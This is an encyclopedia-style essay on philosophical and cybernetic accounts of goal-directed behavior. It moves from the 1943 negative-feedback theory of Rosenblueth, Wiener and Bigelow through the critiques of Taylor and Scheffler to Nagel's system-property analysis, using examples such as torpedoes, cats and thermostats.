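# Cybernetic and teleonomic accounts of purposive behavior

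## What it takes to explain purpose without a mind

Purposive behavior is behavior that tends toward some end, such as a target, a steady temperature or a meal. We usually explain it in people by saying that they want the end and believe their action will bring it about. But much behavior that looks the same comes from things that have no wants, or none that anyone can detect. From the 1940s onward, engineers, biologists and philosophers tried to explain this behavior with the kinds of causes used in the rest of science. Cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in animals and machines, looked for the mechanism that keeps a system on course. Evolutionary biologists, some of whom called end-directedness in living things "teleonomy", sought the explanation in adaptations built up by natural selection.

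A homing torpedo, a virus and a trained game-playing program show the range of cases. The torpedo detects its target and turns when the target turns. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives it as an example of an intrinsically purposeful machine. A virus particle has no motor or steering. It drifts until it touches a suitable cell, whose machinery then makes more virus. Yet almost every part of the particle contributes to that result, and people readily say that the virus is trying to spread. Training produced the game-playing program by adjusting a network's numerical settings over many games in whatever direction made winning more likely. The finished program can win from positions it never met in training, against opponents doing their best to stop it.

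The virus is also a replicator, which is anything that leaves copies of itself, by its own machinery or another's, and whose properties affect how many copies it leaves. Genes and computer worms are replicators too. If one variant of a virus binds to cells more tightly and so leaves more copies, that variant becomes common, and after many rounds the survivors look as if someone had designed them for copying. This can happen without any single particle steering toward anything, which makes replicators a difficult case for any theory of goals.

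### Why purpose troubled science

Physical science explains an event by what came before it, but a goal comes after. If a torpedo swings to port at noon and strikes a ship two minutes later, the strike cannot have moved the rudder. Yet "it turned in order to hit the ship" seems to explain the turn by the strike. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* describes the general puzzle: goal-directed systems act to reach the same end state whatever state they start from, so the end appears to determine the course of action. Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought teleology had a bad name chiefly because people had defined it to imply "a cause subsequent in time to a given effect".

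Most later writers treat the backward cause as a mistake to be removed. Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, disagrees and holds that any reading of teleology within a broadly deterministic framework essentially involves it. On his view, an account that uses only ordinary causes is presumably no longer an account of teleology. But accepting future causes would not be enough, because some ends never come about. Pruss (2015), in *Final causation*, imagines that something interferes and keeps an activity from producing its end. The activity is still just as explicable, but the end does not exist and so cannot explain it. A torpedo that chases a decoy turns for the same sort of reason as one that hits its target, even though it never hits. Whatever explains the turn must therefore already exist when the torpedo turns.

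An intention is an obvious candidate for explaining purpose in human action, because it exists before the act and is still there if the act fails. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recounts that in 1977 the philosopher Ernest Nagel granted that this answer avoids reverse causation, but objected that it leaves out organisms incapable of intentions, parts of organisms, and inanimate systems. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had tried to extend the answer by proposing that goal-talk properly concerns wanting, and applies by analogy to any inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied that he could find no useful sense in which the genetic material of a tadpole developing into a frog resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees with Nagel about the tadpole, but allows that goal-talk in biology may still contain an element of anthropomorphism.

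### Final causes, vital forces and Darwin

Aristotle held that one can explain a thing by its matter, its form, what brought it about, or its end. The end, or final cause, is what something exists or happens for the sake of; the grown oak is the final cause of the acorn's development. He placed this end within the organism's own nature, whereas Plato had traced purpose in the world to a divine craftsman. The mechanical philosophers of the seventeenth century wanted to explain bodies by matter in motion, and science largely kept only the one of Aristotle's four causes that brings a thing about, a choice that *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* finds somewhat cavalier. Vitalists opposed mechanism, holding that physics and chemistry alone could not account for the goal-directed organization of living things, and they added a special force or agency to explain it. The embryologist Hans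 Driesch called his "entelechy" and the philosopher Henri Bergson wrote of an "élan vital", but naming the force did not explain how it produced the right result.

Before Darwin published his theory in 1859, the best explanation of why eyes suit seeing was that God had made them for it, an argument William Paley put in its most influential form in 1802. Natural selection removed the need for a designer. Where organisms vary in heritable ways, and some variations help their bearers survive and reproduce, well-fitted parts accumulate without anyone intending them. Darwin's contemporaries already disagreed about whether this removed purpose from biology or gave it a sounder basis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) notes. The botanist Asa Gray credited Darwin in 1874 with bringing natural science back to teleology, and Darwin answered that the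 remark especially pleased him. A century later the biologist Michael Ghiselin credited him with getting rid of teleology. Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, still finds three positions among Darwinians: that natural purposes are an anthropomorphic error, that they are a useful shorthand for causal stories too long to tell, and that they are real.

Selection explains how bacteria came to have the machinery that carries them toward food, but it does not steer a bacterium from one moment to the next. Something in the bacterium and its surroundings has to do that. The torpedo homes in on its target even though it has no ancestors and did not evolve by selection. So where the machinery came from and how it works are separate questions, and biologists such as Jacques Monod came to treat them that way. They used feedback to explain how goal-directed systems work and natural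 selection to explain why living things have them.

### Two senses of teleology

The word "teleology", which the German philosopher Christian Wolff coined in 1728, can name a phenomenon, such as the way a torpedo follows its target or a mammal's temperature stays near one value. It can also name a form of explanation that accounts for something by citing an end. A person can accept the phenomenon without accepting the explanation. A torpedo does home in on ships, for example, but signals, circuits and rudders account for every turn it makes. The cyberneticists mostly meant the phenomenon, for which "goal-directedness" is a less ambiguous word. Behavior is goal-directed if it tends toward some end state, called the goal state, whatever explains that tendency.

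Teleological explanation need not run backward in time either. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that "the function of X is Z" means that X is there because it does Z, and that Z is a consequence of X's being there. The pumping of earlier hearts kept animals alive to have offspring, and the offspring inherited hearts, so past pumping helps to explain why a present heart exists. The explanation relies on the pumping of earlier hearts, so a heart's own pumping does not have to cause that heart to exist. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) keeps all four of Aristotle's causes, including final causes, as roles within an explanation rather than as extra forces. It treats the final cause of a component as the component's contribution to the continued existence of the organization that makes it possible.

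### Goals and functions

Wright's formula concerns functions, which differ from goals. A function is what a part or trait is for, while a goal belongs to a behavior or process that takes place over time and may or may not reach it. The function of the torpedo's rudder is to steer, while the goal state of the torpedo's run is contact with the ship. Okasha observes that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is. He adds that one can usually restate the goal of a behavior as a goal of the organism. Reaching a warmer place, for example, is both the goal of a swallow's migration and the swallow's goal in flying south. Many statements about function can't easily be restated this way.

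The goal of a behavior is often also its function, as when a bird's dance attracts mates. Wright thought that the two differed in freshwater plankton, which change their depth over the day. Experiments with lamps can establish that this movement keeps the light around the plankton roughly constant, which is its goal. Its function, according to Wright, is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the movement more likely helps them escape predators, but he agrees that its goal and function differ. The plankton respond to light, but selection favored the movement for a benefit that is only correlated with light. Okasha is less persuaded by cases where the benefit results from reaching the goal. Reaching the goal is then itself advantageous, and which step in the causal chain we call the function is partly a matter of convention.

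Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, use the example of a cheetah to show that a goal is always relative to a time horizon. One can equally well say that the cheetah's goal is to catch prey or to produce offspring. Likewise, a drifting virus particle does hardly anything over a few seconds that one could call pursuit, and its copying looks like a goal only over many generations.

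### Four tests for a naturalization

To naturalize purpose is to explain what goal-directedness is using only what the sciences describe. Bourrat and Barron grant that physics contains no goals, which a skeptic could take to mean that there is nothing to naturalize. But they point out that an organism typically maintains itself and reproduces, while a soup of the same lipids, proteins and nucleotides does neither. That difference needs explaining even if "goal" turns out to be the wrong word for it. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, starts instead from a similarity, and asks what a heat-seeking missile and a falcon have in common when both pursue their targets despite obstacles.

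An account of goal-directedness should use only ordinary causes, require no mind, exclude trivial cases such as a falling stone, and allow for goals that a system fails to reach. The first two requirements address old suspicions about teleology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the biologist Ernst Mayr gave four reasons why teleological notions remain controversial in biology: they seem to posit a life force, to require causes in the future, to conflict with mechanistic explanation for both those reasons, and to attribute the action of a mind where there is none. The requirements about falling stones and missed goals are needed because an account could avoid all four problems and still misclassify which systems are goal-directed.

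An explanation of purpose without a mind must use only ordinary causes, which precede or accompany what they explain and belong to kinds science already recognizes. This requirement excludes entelechies and future ends. It allows historical explanations, since natural selection and the training of a network are both sequences of ordinary causes.

An account of purpose without a mind cannot rely on the wants and beliefs of the system or its maker. Tugby argues that grounding a machine's goal in its designer's intention explains one teleological notion by another. This is consistent with people having intentions. The system also need not contain a complete representation of its goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a paper on goals in AI systems, uses the example of a mouse that heads for cheese. The mouse can be directed toward the cheese without being aware of the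 whole goal, because the environment partly defines what the goal is.

Reaching the same end state from many starting points is not enough to make behavior goal-directed, because simple physical systems do this too. A stone falls to the ground from any height, and a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a pendulum returning to rest with a woodpecker hunting for grubs. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* also requires that the end state be far from equilibrium, so that the system must keep using energy to reach and hold it. This requirement excludes the marble and the pendulum, but it is less successful at excluding a candle flame, which also consumes energy to keep its form.

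Researchers disagree about how much else to exclude. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that defining agency by stability or self-correction is too permissive, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats can all show stable or recurrent behavior, as cells do. Cybernetic theorists, however, treat the thermostat as a standard example of what they want to explain. Nahas and Sachs, in *What’s at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, describe how the anthropologist Terrence Deacon excludes flames and whirlpools because outside conditions produce them and no unified structure of their own keeps them going. Nahas and Sachs suspect that some of these disputes have no single answer. Accounts meant to fill gaps in biological theory and accounts meant to find a place for mind in nature have different aims, so they may reasonably draw the line in different places, though both exclude the stone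 and the marble.

It is hard to infer a system's goal from its results when the system fails to reach it. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat is surely after something, but judging by its crouch, it could as well be waiting for a bird as for a mouse. An account therefore has to explain both why a system that fails still has a goal and which goal it has. It could appeal to what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared, but this makes it harder to exclude trivial cases. A stone that lodges on a ledge would have reached the ground if the ledge had not been there, so an account that is too generous about failure will have to say that the stone missed its goal.

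## Purpose as error correction: the 1943 feedback account

In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed restricting the word "teleological", which most earlier writers had used more broadly, to behavior controlled by negative feedback. A system with negative feedback detects the difference between its present state and a goal state, and responds in a way that reduces the difference. For example, a torpedo that points away from its target is off course before it turns, so the error can cause the turn and no future event has to.

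### From gunnery to behavior

Engineers used negative feedback long before anyone offered it as an account of purpose. It governed steam engines in the nineteenth century and later kept houses at a steady temperature. The historian Otto Mayr (not the biologist Ernst Mayr) quotes a definition that American electrical engineers adopted in 1951, in which a feedback control system compares two variables and uses the difference to keep them in a prescribed relationship.

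The 1943 paper came out of a wartime weapons project. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, were trying to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so the gunner must aim where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. The predictor would calculate that position from tracking data. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, reports that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as action that reduces the gap between an actual state and an intended one. Here the gap was between the aircraft and the exploding shell.

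Wiener and Bigelow also knew that if a feedback machine corrects too hard, it overshoots, corrects back even harder, and swings more and more widely. Wiener asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients did something similar when trying to pick up a pencil. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was such a condition, called purpose tremor, and that it often accompanied injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Nahas (2025) retells this exchange in *Organisms as Agents*, based on Wiener's account.

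Nahas traces the idea of finding purpose in behavior to an earlier, loose group of American philosophers and psychologists, the "purposive behaviorists". They agreed with stricter behaviorists that psychology should study what animals do and not what people report about their inner lives, but they thought an observer could find purpose in what animals do. In 1915 one of them, Edwin Holt, imagined a swimming creature with an eyespot on one side and a fin on the other. Light on the eyespot makes the fin beat, and the creature turns in a circle. If it has a second eyespot and fin, arranged the opposite way, it swims toward the light, because whenever it veers off, the light falls on the eyespot that turns it back. Holt thought that purpose is this sort of relation between an animal's behavior and an object in its environment.

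Ralph Barton Perry, who taught at Harvard alongside Holt, was already questioning in 1917 whether a thermostat could have a purpose. Its response offsets a change in temperature, but Perry saw no sense in adding that it responds *in order to* offset the change. He wanted evidence of learning, as when an animal tries one action after another, keeps the one that works, and so adopts it as a means to an end. Edward Tolman, who took courses with both men, first held that purpose can be observed directly in behavior, but after criticism from a student he conceded that observers infer it.

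Wiener attended Holt's and Perry's courses too, between 1911 and 1913, but Nahas calls the evidence that they influenced cybernetics limited and circumstantial. Wiener complained in 1942 that no behaviorist had ever really understood the possibilities of behavior. Still, the 1943 paper clearly resembles Holt's work. Holt's two-finned swimmer is in effect a feedback device. But the paper does not include Perry's requirement of learning.

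### The classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin by distinguishing two ways of studying an object. A functional study covers how the object's parts are put together and how they work. A behavioristic study covers only inputs, which are outside events that change the object, and outputs, which are changes the object produces in its surroundings. Functional study reveals deep differences between organisms and machines. A human eye, for example, takes in a scene through about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods at once, whereas a television receiver of the time built up its picture by scanning, at about 20 million signals a second. Researchers using the behavioristic method can still put an organism and a machine in the same class if the two respond to their surroundings in the same way.

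"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" then divides behavior into two classes, divides one of those in two, and continues in this way. The first division is based on the source of energy. Behavior is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, possibly from a store it filled earlier, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone behaves passively, and so does a soaring bird, which controls the energy of the air but supplies none.

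"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behavior into purposeful and random. Behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, a phrase that leaves part of the judgment to the observer and that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admit is vague. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They support the distinction with the example of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water selects a purpose, and the movements follow without the person choosing which muscles to contract or in what order. Physiologists had largely failed to explain voluntary action by stimulating the motor regions of the brain. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggest that they failed because the electrode triggers a movement without a purpose.

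Some machines are purposeful in this sense and others are not. Makers design a roulette wheel to favor no number. A clock is orderly and serves a purpose, but its movement is not directed toward any final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but one can fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself performs. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* objects to the roulette example because a wheel that failed to produce random numbers would be a costly failure. But that objection concerns the purpose people have for the wheel. Rosenblueth and his coauthors were asking whether the wheel's own motion tends toward an end, which a fair wheel's motion does not.

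"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" further divides purposeful behavior by whether signals from the goal change the behavior while it is under way. The paper uses "feedback" only for negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain an output that would otherwise go past it. Engineers also use the word for any return of output as input. This includes the positive feedback in some amplifiers, where the returned signal has the same sign as the original and adds to it.

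Some feedback behavior is predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, but there is no evidence that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is about to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this first-order prediction because the cat has to extrapolate only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Anti-aircraft gunners faced the same problem. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order.

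An animal's senses and nervous system limit how well it can predict. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell indicates distance but not time. The number of paths an animal must foresee is a rough measure of a prediction's difficulty. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests, without experimental support, that rats and dogs may be unable to make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this may be part of what separates them from humans.

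### How correction succeeds and fails

Suppose a machine measures its distance from a goal at regular steps and removes a fraction *k* of this error each time. Each error is then (1 − *k*) times the last. A negative error means the machine has gone past the goal.

| *k* | Errors after one, two and three steps, starting from 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | It approaches the goal from one side |
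| 1.5 | −5, 2.5, −1.25 | It overshoots, but by less each time |
| 2 | −10, 10, −10 | It swings back and forth forever |
| 2.2 | −12, 14.4, −17.3 | It swings more and more widely |

The machine settles on its goal only if *k* lies between 0 and 2. A negative *k* is positive feedback: with *k* = −0.2 the errors are 12, 14.4 and 17.3, and the machine moves steadily away from its goal. With *k* = 2.2 the errors are just as large because the machine corrects far too hard, even though each correction starts in the right direction.

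Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this failure as inadequate damping. Real machines respond with some delay, so a correction may take effect only after the machine has begun to swing back, and then it adds to the swing. At certain frequencies of oscillation, negative feedback in effect becomes positive. The paper's hypothetical example is a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots it badly, receives an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again, and finally misses.

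Prediction helps when the goal is moving, as the same arithmetic shows. Suppose that *k* is 0.5 and the goal moves one unit farther away at every step. An initial error of 10 shrinks to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and eventually levels off at 2. The machine never reaches the goal because it always corrects for where the goal was. If it also allowed for the next unit of movement, the remaining gap would close. An amoeba following a moving source lags in this way, but a cat can predict a mouse's path and intercept it.

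A patient with cerebellar disease shows no obvious disturbance of movement at rest. But when an examiner asks the patient to carry a glass of water from the table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. The evidence is the patient's resemblance to a badly damped machine, which is weak support, since other faults in a nervous system might produce the same swings. The suggestion still gave physiologists a definite hypothesis to test, and Wiener later described the paper as a program for a large body of experimental work.

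### Does all purposeful behavior need feedback?

A snake striking at a frog, or a frog at a fly, moves too fast to correct its movement, because a nerve impulse would hardly have time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles before the strike was over. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore class these strikes as purposeful behavior without feedback. Yet a few lines earlier they write that all purposeful behavior "may be considered to require negative feed-back". These statements contradict each other if "feedback" means the same thing in both.

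Nahas suggests that the meaning shifts: a signal from the goal starts every purposeful act, but such signals keep adjusting the act only in teleological behavior. The sentence after the general claim fits this reading, since it requires only that signals from the goal direct the behavior "at some time". The frog meets that condition because it sees the fly before it strikes. But a signal that only starts a movement corrects no error, and the authors had just defined negative feedback as error correction.

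The looser sense does not cover every example in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" either. The paper also mentions a machine set to run into a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. No signal from the object ever reaches the machine. A signal may have reached the person who aimed it, but the same is true of a gun, and the paper denies that a gun is intrinsically purposeful.

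Keeping the classification and dropping the general claim is more consistent. Feedback then accounts only for purposeful behavior in which signals from the goal guide the movement along the way. This leaves much unexplained, including a snake's strike, which looks as purposive as a cat's chase but whose accuracy must come from whatever sets its direction in advance. Ernst Mayr later made a related complaint, that feedback improves the precision of goal-seeking behavior but does not initiate it.

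"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is also puzzling on causation. It calls purposefulness "quite independent of causality, initial or final", although in any feedback device each signal helps cause the next correction. Nahas considers several interpretations and prefers one based on the paper's two methods of study. Causes belong to the functional study of an object's insides, and purpose belongs to the behavioristic study of what it does. The worry about backward causation then comes from mixing the two by looking for the goal among the causes. The paper adds that a feedback system can be fully deterministic, so the opposite of teleology is non-teleology rather than determinism. On Nahas's preferred reading, however, calling a torpedo purposeful only describes its behavior, and its circuits explain each turn.

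### The exchange with Taylor

Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) gave the new field its name, and by 1950 the 1943 paper seemed more important than it had at first. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) objected to most of the 1943 definitions. The paper defines behavior as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, so a perfectly still object would be behaving whenever things moved around it. Taylor also noticed that the definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the authors use once and never explain. The word ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation, and almost any process ends with an object in some relation to something else.

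Nahas recounts two of Taylor's examples. In the first, someone adds a weight to a roulette wheel so that it has a preferred resting place. In the second, a clock happens to break down at midnight on the first of January, so its hands reach a definite position at a definite time. By the 1943 definition, these changes would make the wheel and the clock intrinsically purposeful.

Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a machine's behavior without tacitly bringing in human purposes. His restatement of negative feedback, which does not mention a goal, helps to show why. He suggested that an object is under such control when the effects of its behavior act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. In a heated room, the heater and the heat loss balance at a certain temperature, and one might say that this temperature counts as the goal only because somebody wanted the room that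 warm. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* traces the dispute to a more general charge, that talk of purpose was superfluous because ordinary efficient causes could explain everything described in the 1943 account.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener replied without Bigelow and with some irritation, remarking that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in the 1943 paper. They conceded his point about the weighted roulette wheel, and Nahas notes that their revised classification allows for behavior that is passive yet purposeful, as in the wheel and the compass needle. But they still maintained their central claim that one must be able to recognize purpose "from the nature of the act", without studying or speculating about the structure of the thing that acts.

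They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if a car following a man along a road to run him down had mechanical senses and controls instead of a driver. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, uses the passage as an epigraph. Tugby cites another of their examples, a weapon that, because of how it is built, targets innocent victims against its designer's intentions. If a machine's goal can differ from what its maker wanted, then at least some machine goals are not just human purposes.

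The car example supports Rosenblueth and Wiener's view well, since the car swerves when the man swerves, and he would be wise to treat it as purposeful whatever was steering it. The compass needle is a poor example because it swings back to north from any direction, much as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Once they had counted the needle as purposeful, they had no clear reason to exclude the marble. They could still exclude both from the class of active behavior controlled by feedback. But then feedback distinguishes the torpedo from the trivial cases, and their general definition of purpose adds very little to that distinction.

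Taylor's rejoinder appeared in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science*. He accepted the complaint that he had never said what he took purpose to be, though he did not think this weakened his criticisms, and he now supplied a definition. By his definition, behavior is purposeful when the agent desires something, believes the behavior will help bring it about, and acts as it does for that reason. He meant "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also pointed out that Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis more than thirty years before, including the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

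Taylor's definition separates the murderous driver from the broken clock. But it groups the homing torpedo with the clock, unless a torpedo has desires and beliefs in some very thin sense, so using it means giving up the attempt to explain purpose without appealing to a mind. His clock is also a better objection to the 1943 definition of a goal than to feedback, because the broken clock does not correct anything. If someone pushes its hands past midnight, they stay where they are. A requirement of feedback would have excluded the clock, but Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had treated behavior with feedback as only one kind of purposive behavior. To require feedback, they would have had to stop counting the frog's behavior as purposive.

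### The missing goal object

In the 1943 account, a goal is a relation to some other object or event, and that object sends the signals that guide behavior. Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that the object may not exist. A cat may crouch at an empty mousehole to catch a mouse, even though no mouse is sending it signals and there is no distance between cat and mouse for it to reduce. Perry had met the same difficulty in 1918 with the case of someone hunting for a pin, who is not after any particular pin and can go on looking when there is none to find. According to Nahas, Perry answered that the missing pin is related to the search as a missing key is to a lock, in that it would fit if it existed. The comparison is apt, but a lock's inner shape determines which keys would fit, and Perry never made clear what in the searcher corresponds to that shape.

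Past behavior could explain what makes it true that the cat is after a mouse. Cats that crouched in this way have often gone on to catch mice, so an observer can assign the goal from that record. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's theory of goal-directedness invites this explanation, which works well enough for cats but not for a system that has never succeeded. Tugby gives the example of a badly damped machine that always overshoots its target and never recovers, so an observer would have no past successes from which to learn its goal.

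Tugby thinks a theory of this kind does better to appeal to what the cat would do if a mouse appeared: pursue it, adjusting course until it caught it. Scheffler had already pointed out that the cat would also pursue a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it is not crouching at the hole for cream. The test can also fail to identify a real goal. Suppose that if a mouse came out, the cat's owner would at that moment offer the cat some salmon, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. Then it is false that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, even though it is waiting for one.

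A defender can deal with the salmon case by stipulating that the cat's relevant psychological and physical properties stay the same during the test, but outside interference is still a problem. For example, a bird of prey might hunt animals whose unusual shadows regularly disorient it, so that it wounds them but never kills them. The bird itself has not changed, and it reliably wounds, but its goal is to kill. Adding "if nothing gets in the way" does not help. A list of possible obstacles would never end, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the test amounts only to the claim that the bird would succeed unless something stopped it. Tugby therefore explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real and irreducible property that makes statements about what a system would do true. On this view, the bird can still have the goal of killing, but goals are no longer explained in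 other terms.

These counterexamples all assume that we already know what the animal wants, but we do not know this about a torpedo. A torpedo steering by sound through an empty sea would chase a noisy decoy as readily as a ship if either appeared. It seems reasonable to say that its goal is contact with a source of that kind of noise, and that only the navy is after ships. For simple machines, then, Scheffler's problem of too many goals may show only that we have described the goal too specifically. The cat is a harder case because it can wait for a mouse in particular.

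Another reply puts the goal inside the system. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has that setting whether or not the room ever reaches 20 degrees, and its error is the difference between the setting and a reading. This reply keeps the mechanics of feedback and drops only the claim that signals must come from the goal. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* applies a version of it to learning animals and people, treating a goal as a representation drawn from past experience. Someone who jogs to stay healthy acts on an existing belief that exercise and health are connected, and a cat that has caught mice before might act on something comparable. Tugby objects that very simple goal-directed systems can hardly contain representations of their goals in any literal sense. This is a fair point about the torpedo, which may contain nothing that represents a ship, only a circuit that turns it toward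 the louder side. The objection is less persuasive about the cat, but if something in the cat's brain determines that it is waiting for a mouse, then its goal depends on its internal structure, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had said an observer should not need to study.

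## Nagel's analysis of goal-directed systems

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, proposed that a system is directed toward a state if changes that would otherwise end that state set off compensating changes in the system's parts that preserve it. Unlike the 1943 account, this does not require an outside object that sends signals. Nagel presented the analysis in 1961, in chapter 12 of his book *The Structure of Science*, and revised it in a lecture in 1977. He tried to define goal-directedness without any word that already implies a purpose, to show that biologists who explain things by their ends reason much as physicists do.

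Nagel's analysis covers only how a system works now. Tugby notes that, on theories of this kind, even a system that came together by accident could count as goal-directed if its parts worked in the right way.

### Plasticity and correlation

Nagel built on two earlier proposals. In 1947 R. B. Braithwaite identified plasticity, the capacity to reach the same goal state by different routes or from different starting points. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, illustrates it with a rat in a maze that has food at the center. If the rat can find the food from any entrance, its behavior is plastic. If it succeeds from only one entrance and starts scratching its ear whenever it begins elsewhere, its behavior is not directed at the food. Braithwaite used "variancy" for the range of conditions under which a system reaches its goal, so more plastic behavior has a wider variancy.

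Andrew Woodfield objected that one can make any behavior look plastic by describing its starting points finely enough. If we move a single molecule in the maze, the rat that succeeds from only one entrance now has, strictly speaking, two starting points from which it succeeds, and we can find thousands more in the same way. Kodaj replies that this trick describes the start in far more detail than the finish. If we describe both at the same level of detail, the thousands of starting points lead to thousands of slightly different end states, and the behavior no longer looks plastic. The reply works, but deciding how different two starting points must be to count as two still takes some judgment.

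Plasticity also fails to pick out a single goal. As Israel Scheffler pointed out, anything that always accompanies the goal will pass the same test. If the rat always defecates after eating, it reaches defecation from as many entrances as it reaches food. Kodaj suggests preventing the by-product and checking whether the rat still gets to the food. That would work for defecation but not for heartbeat, because a rat whose heart has been stopped cannot eat. Kodaj would disregard heartbeat because it is present in every situation the rat survives, whatever the rat is doing. He admits that the precise solution is far from obvious, but thinks the same problem arises for any disposition. When a glass breaks, for example, its fragments always exert a tiny gravitational pull on one another, but we do not say that the glass was disposed to produce that pull.

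The other proposal came from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950). Sommerhoff wanted to say what makes a system goal-directed, whether or not it is alive or capable of intentions, and Okasha reports that Nagel approved of this aim. For example, when a chicken pecks at grain, the place where its beak lands matches the position of the grain over a wide range of positions. Sommerhoff called this kind of match "directive correlation". He also required the two variables, grain position and beak position, to be independent, meaning that no law makes a beak land where a grain happens to be. Someone could build a mechanical chicken that always pecked the same spot, or one that always pecked just to the left of the grain, so the real chicken's accuracy depends on how the chicken works.

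Feedback could not explain the snake's strike, but directive correlation covers it, because the strike's direction matches the frog's position and would still have matched if the frog had been somewhere else. Cyberneticians took an interest in the idea. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who wrote on self-regulating machines, restated it in set theory in his private journal in 1958, as ashby.info's *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* records.

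### The definition of 1961

Nagel's definition describes a system S in a given environment and a state G that S can be in. Whether S is in G at a given moment depends on the values of several variables, say A, B and C, at that moment. Nagel calls the system "directively organized" with respect to G, over some period, if it meets these conditions:

1. Within certain limits, any value of A is compatible with any values of B and C at the same moment.
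2. A can change in a way that would take S out of G if B and C stayed as they were.
3. When A changes in such a way, again within certain limits, B or C also changes, and the combined result is that S is in G.

None of these conditions mentions a purpose or a future cause. The second is hypothetical, since it concerns what would happen if B and C stayed the same, but engineers make the same kind of claim when they say that a bridge would collapse under a heavier truck. Experimenters can often test the second condition by holding B and C fixed.

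As an example with invented numbers, let G be the state in which an animal's heat production is within 1 unit of its heat loss, and suppose that both start at 5. A cold wind raises the loss to 8. If production stayed at 5, the gap would be 3 and G would end. But the animal shivers, which raises production to 7.5 and keeps the gap to 0.5. If production cannot exceed 12, the animal can preserve G up to a loss of 13. At a loss of 15, the gap is at least 3, so shivering cannot preserve G.

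The animal meets the first condition because no law of nature rules out a heat loss of 8 with a heat production of 5, which is what would happen if the animal could not shiver. The limits matter because every real system has them. An animal that falls into freezing water and loses heat at 15 units does not show that animals lack this goal, since Nagel attributes the goal based on what happens when heat loss is between 5 and 13.

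Production takes time to rise, which creates a small difficulty. If the wind picks up gradually, the gap may never exceed 1, but if it picks up suddenly, G lapses until the shivering takes effect. Bedau notes that theories of this kind therefore require only that a system oscillate around its goal state or get ever closer to it.

The definition also fits a state the system already occupies better than one it is still pursuing. A falcon chasing a pigeon has not caught it, so there is no goal state to preserve yet. The easiest remedy is to let G be the state of being on a course that leads to the pigeon. Tugby similarly defines persistence in terms of compensating changes that keep a system on a causal path toward the outcome when a disturbance occurs. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome without those changes.

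### The three conditions of 1977

In the first of his John Dewey Lectures, given at Columbia in March 1977, Nagel compared three views of goal-directed processes. He rejected the view that goals require intentions. He also rejected Ernst Mayr's view that goal-directed processes follow a program, partly because people recognize such processes without being able to inspect any program. He defended what he called the system-property view, which holds that whether a system is goal-directed depends on how its parts are organized.

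This version has three conditions. The system's behavior must be plastic, in Braithwaite's sense. It must also be persistent, meaning that the system adjusts, within limits, to internal or external changes that could keep it from the goal state. Finally, the variables that control the behavior must be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

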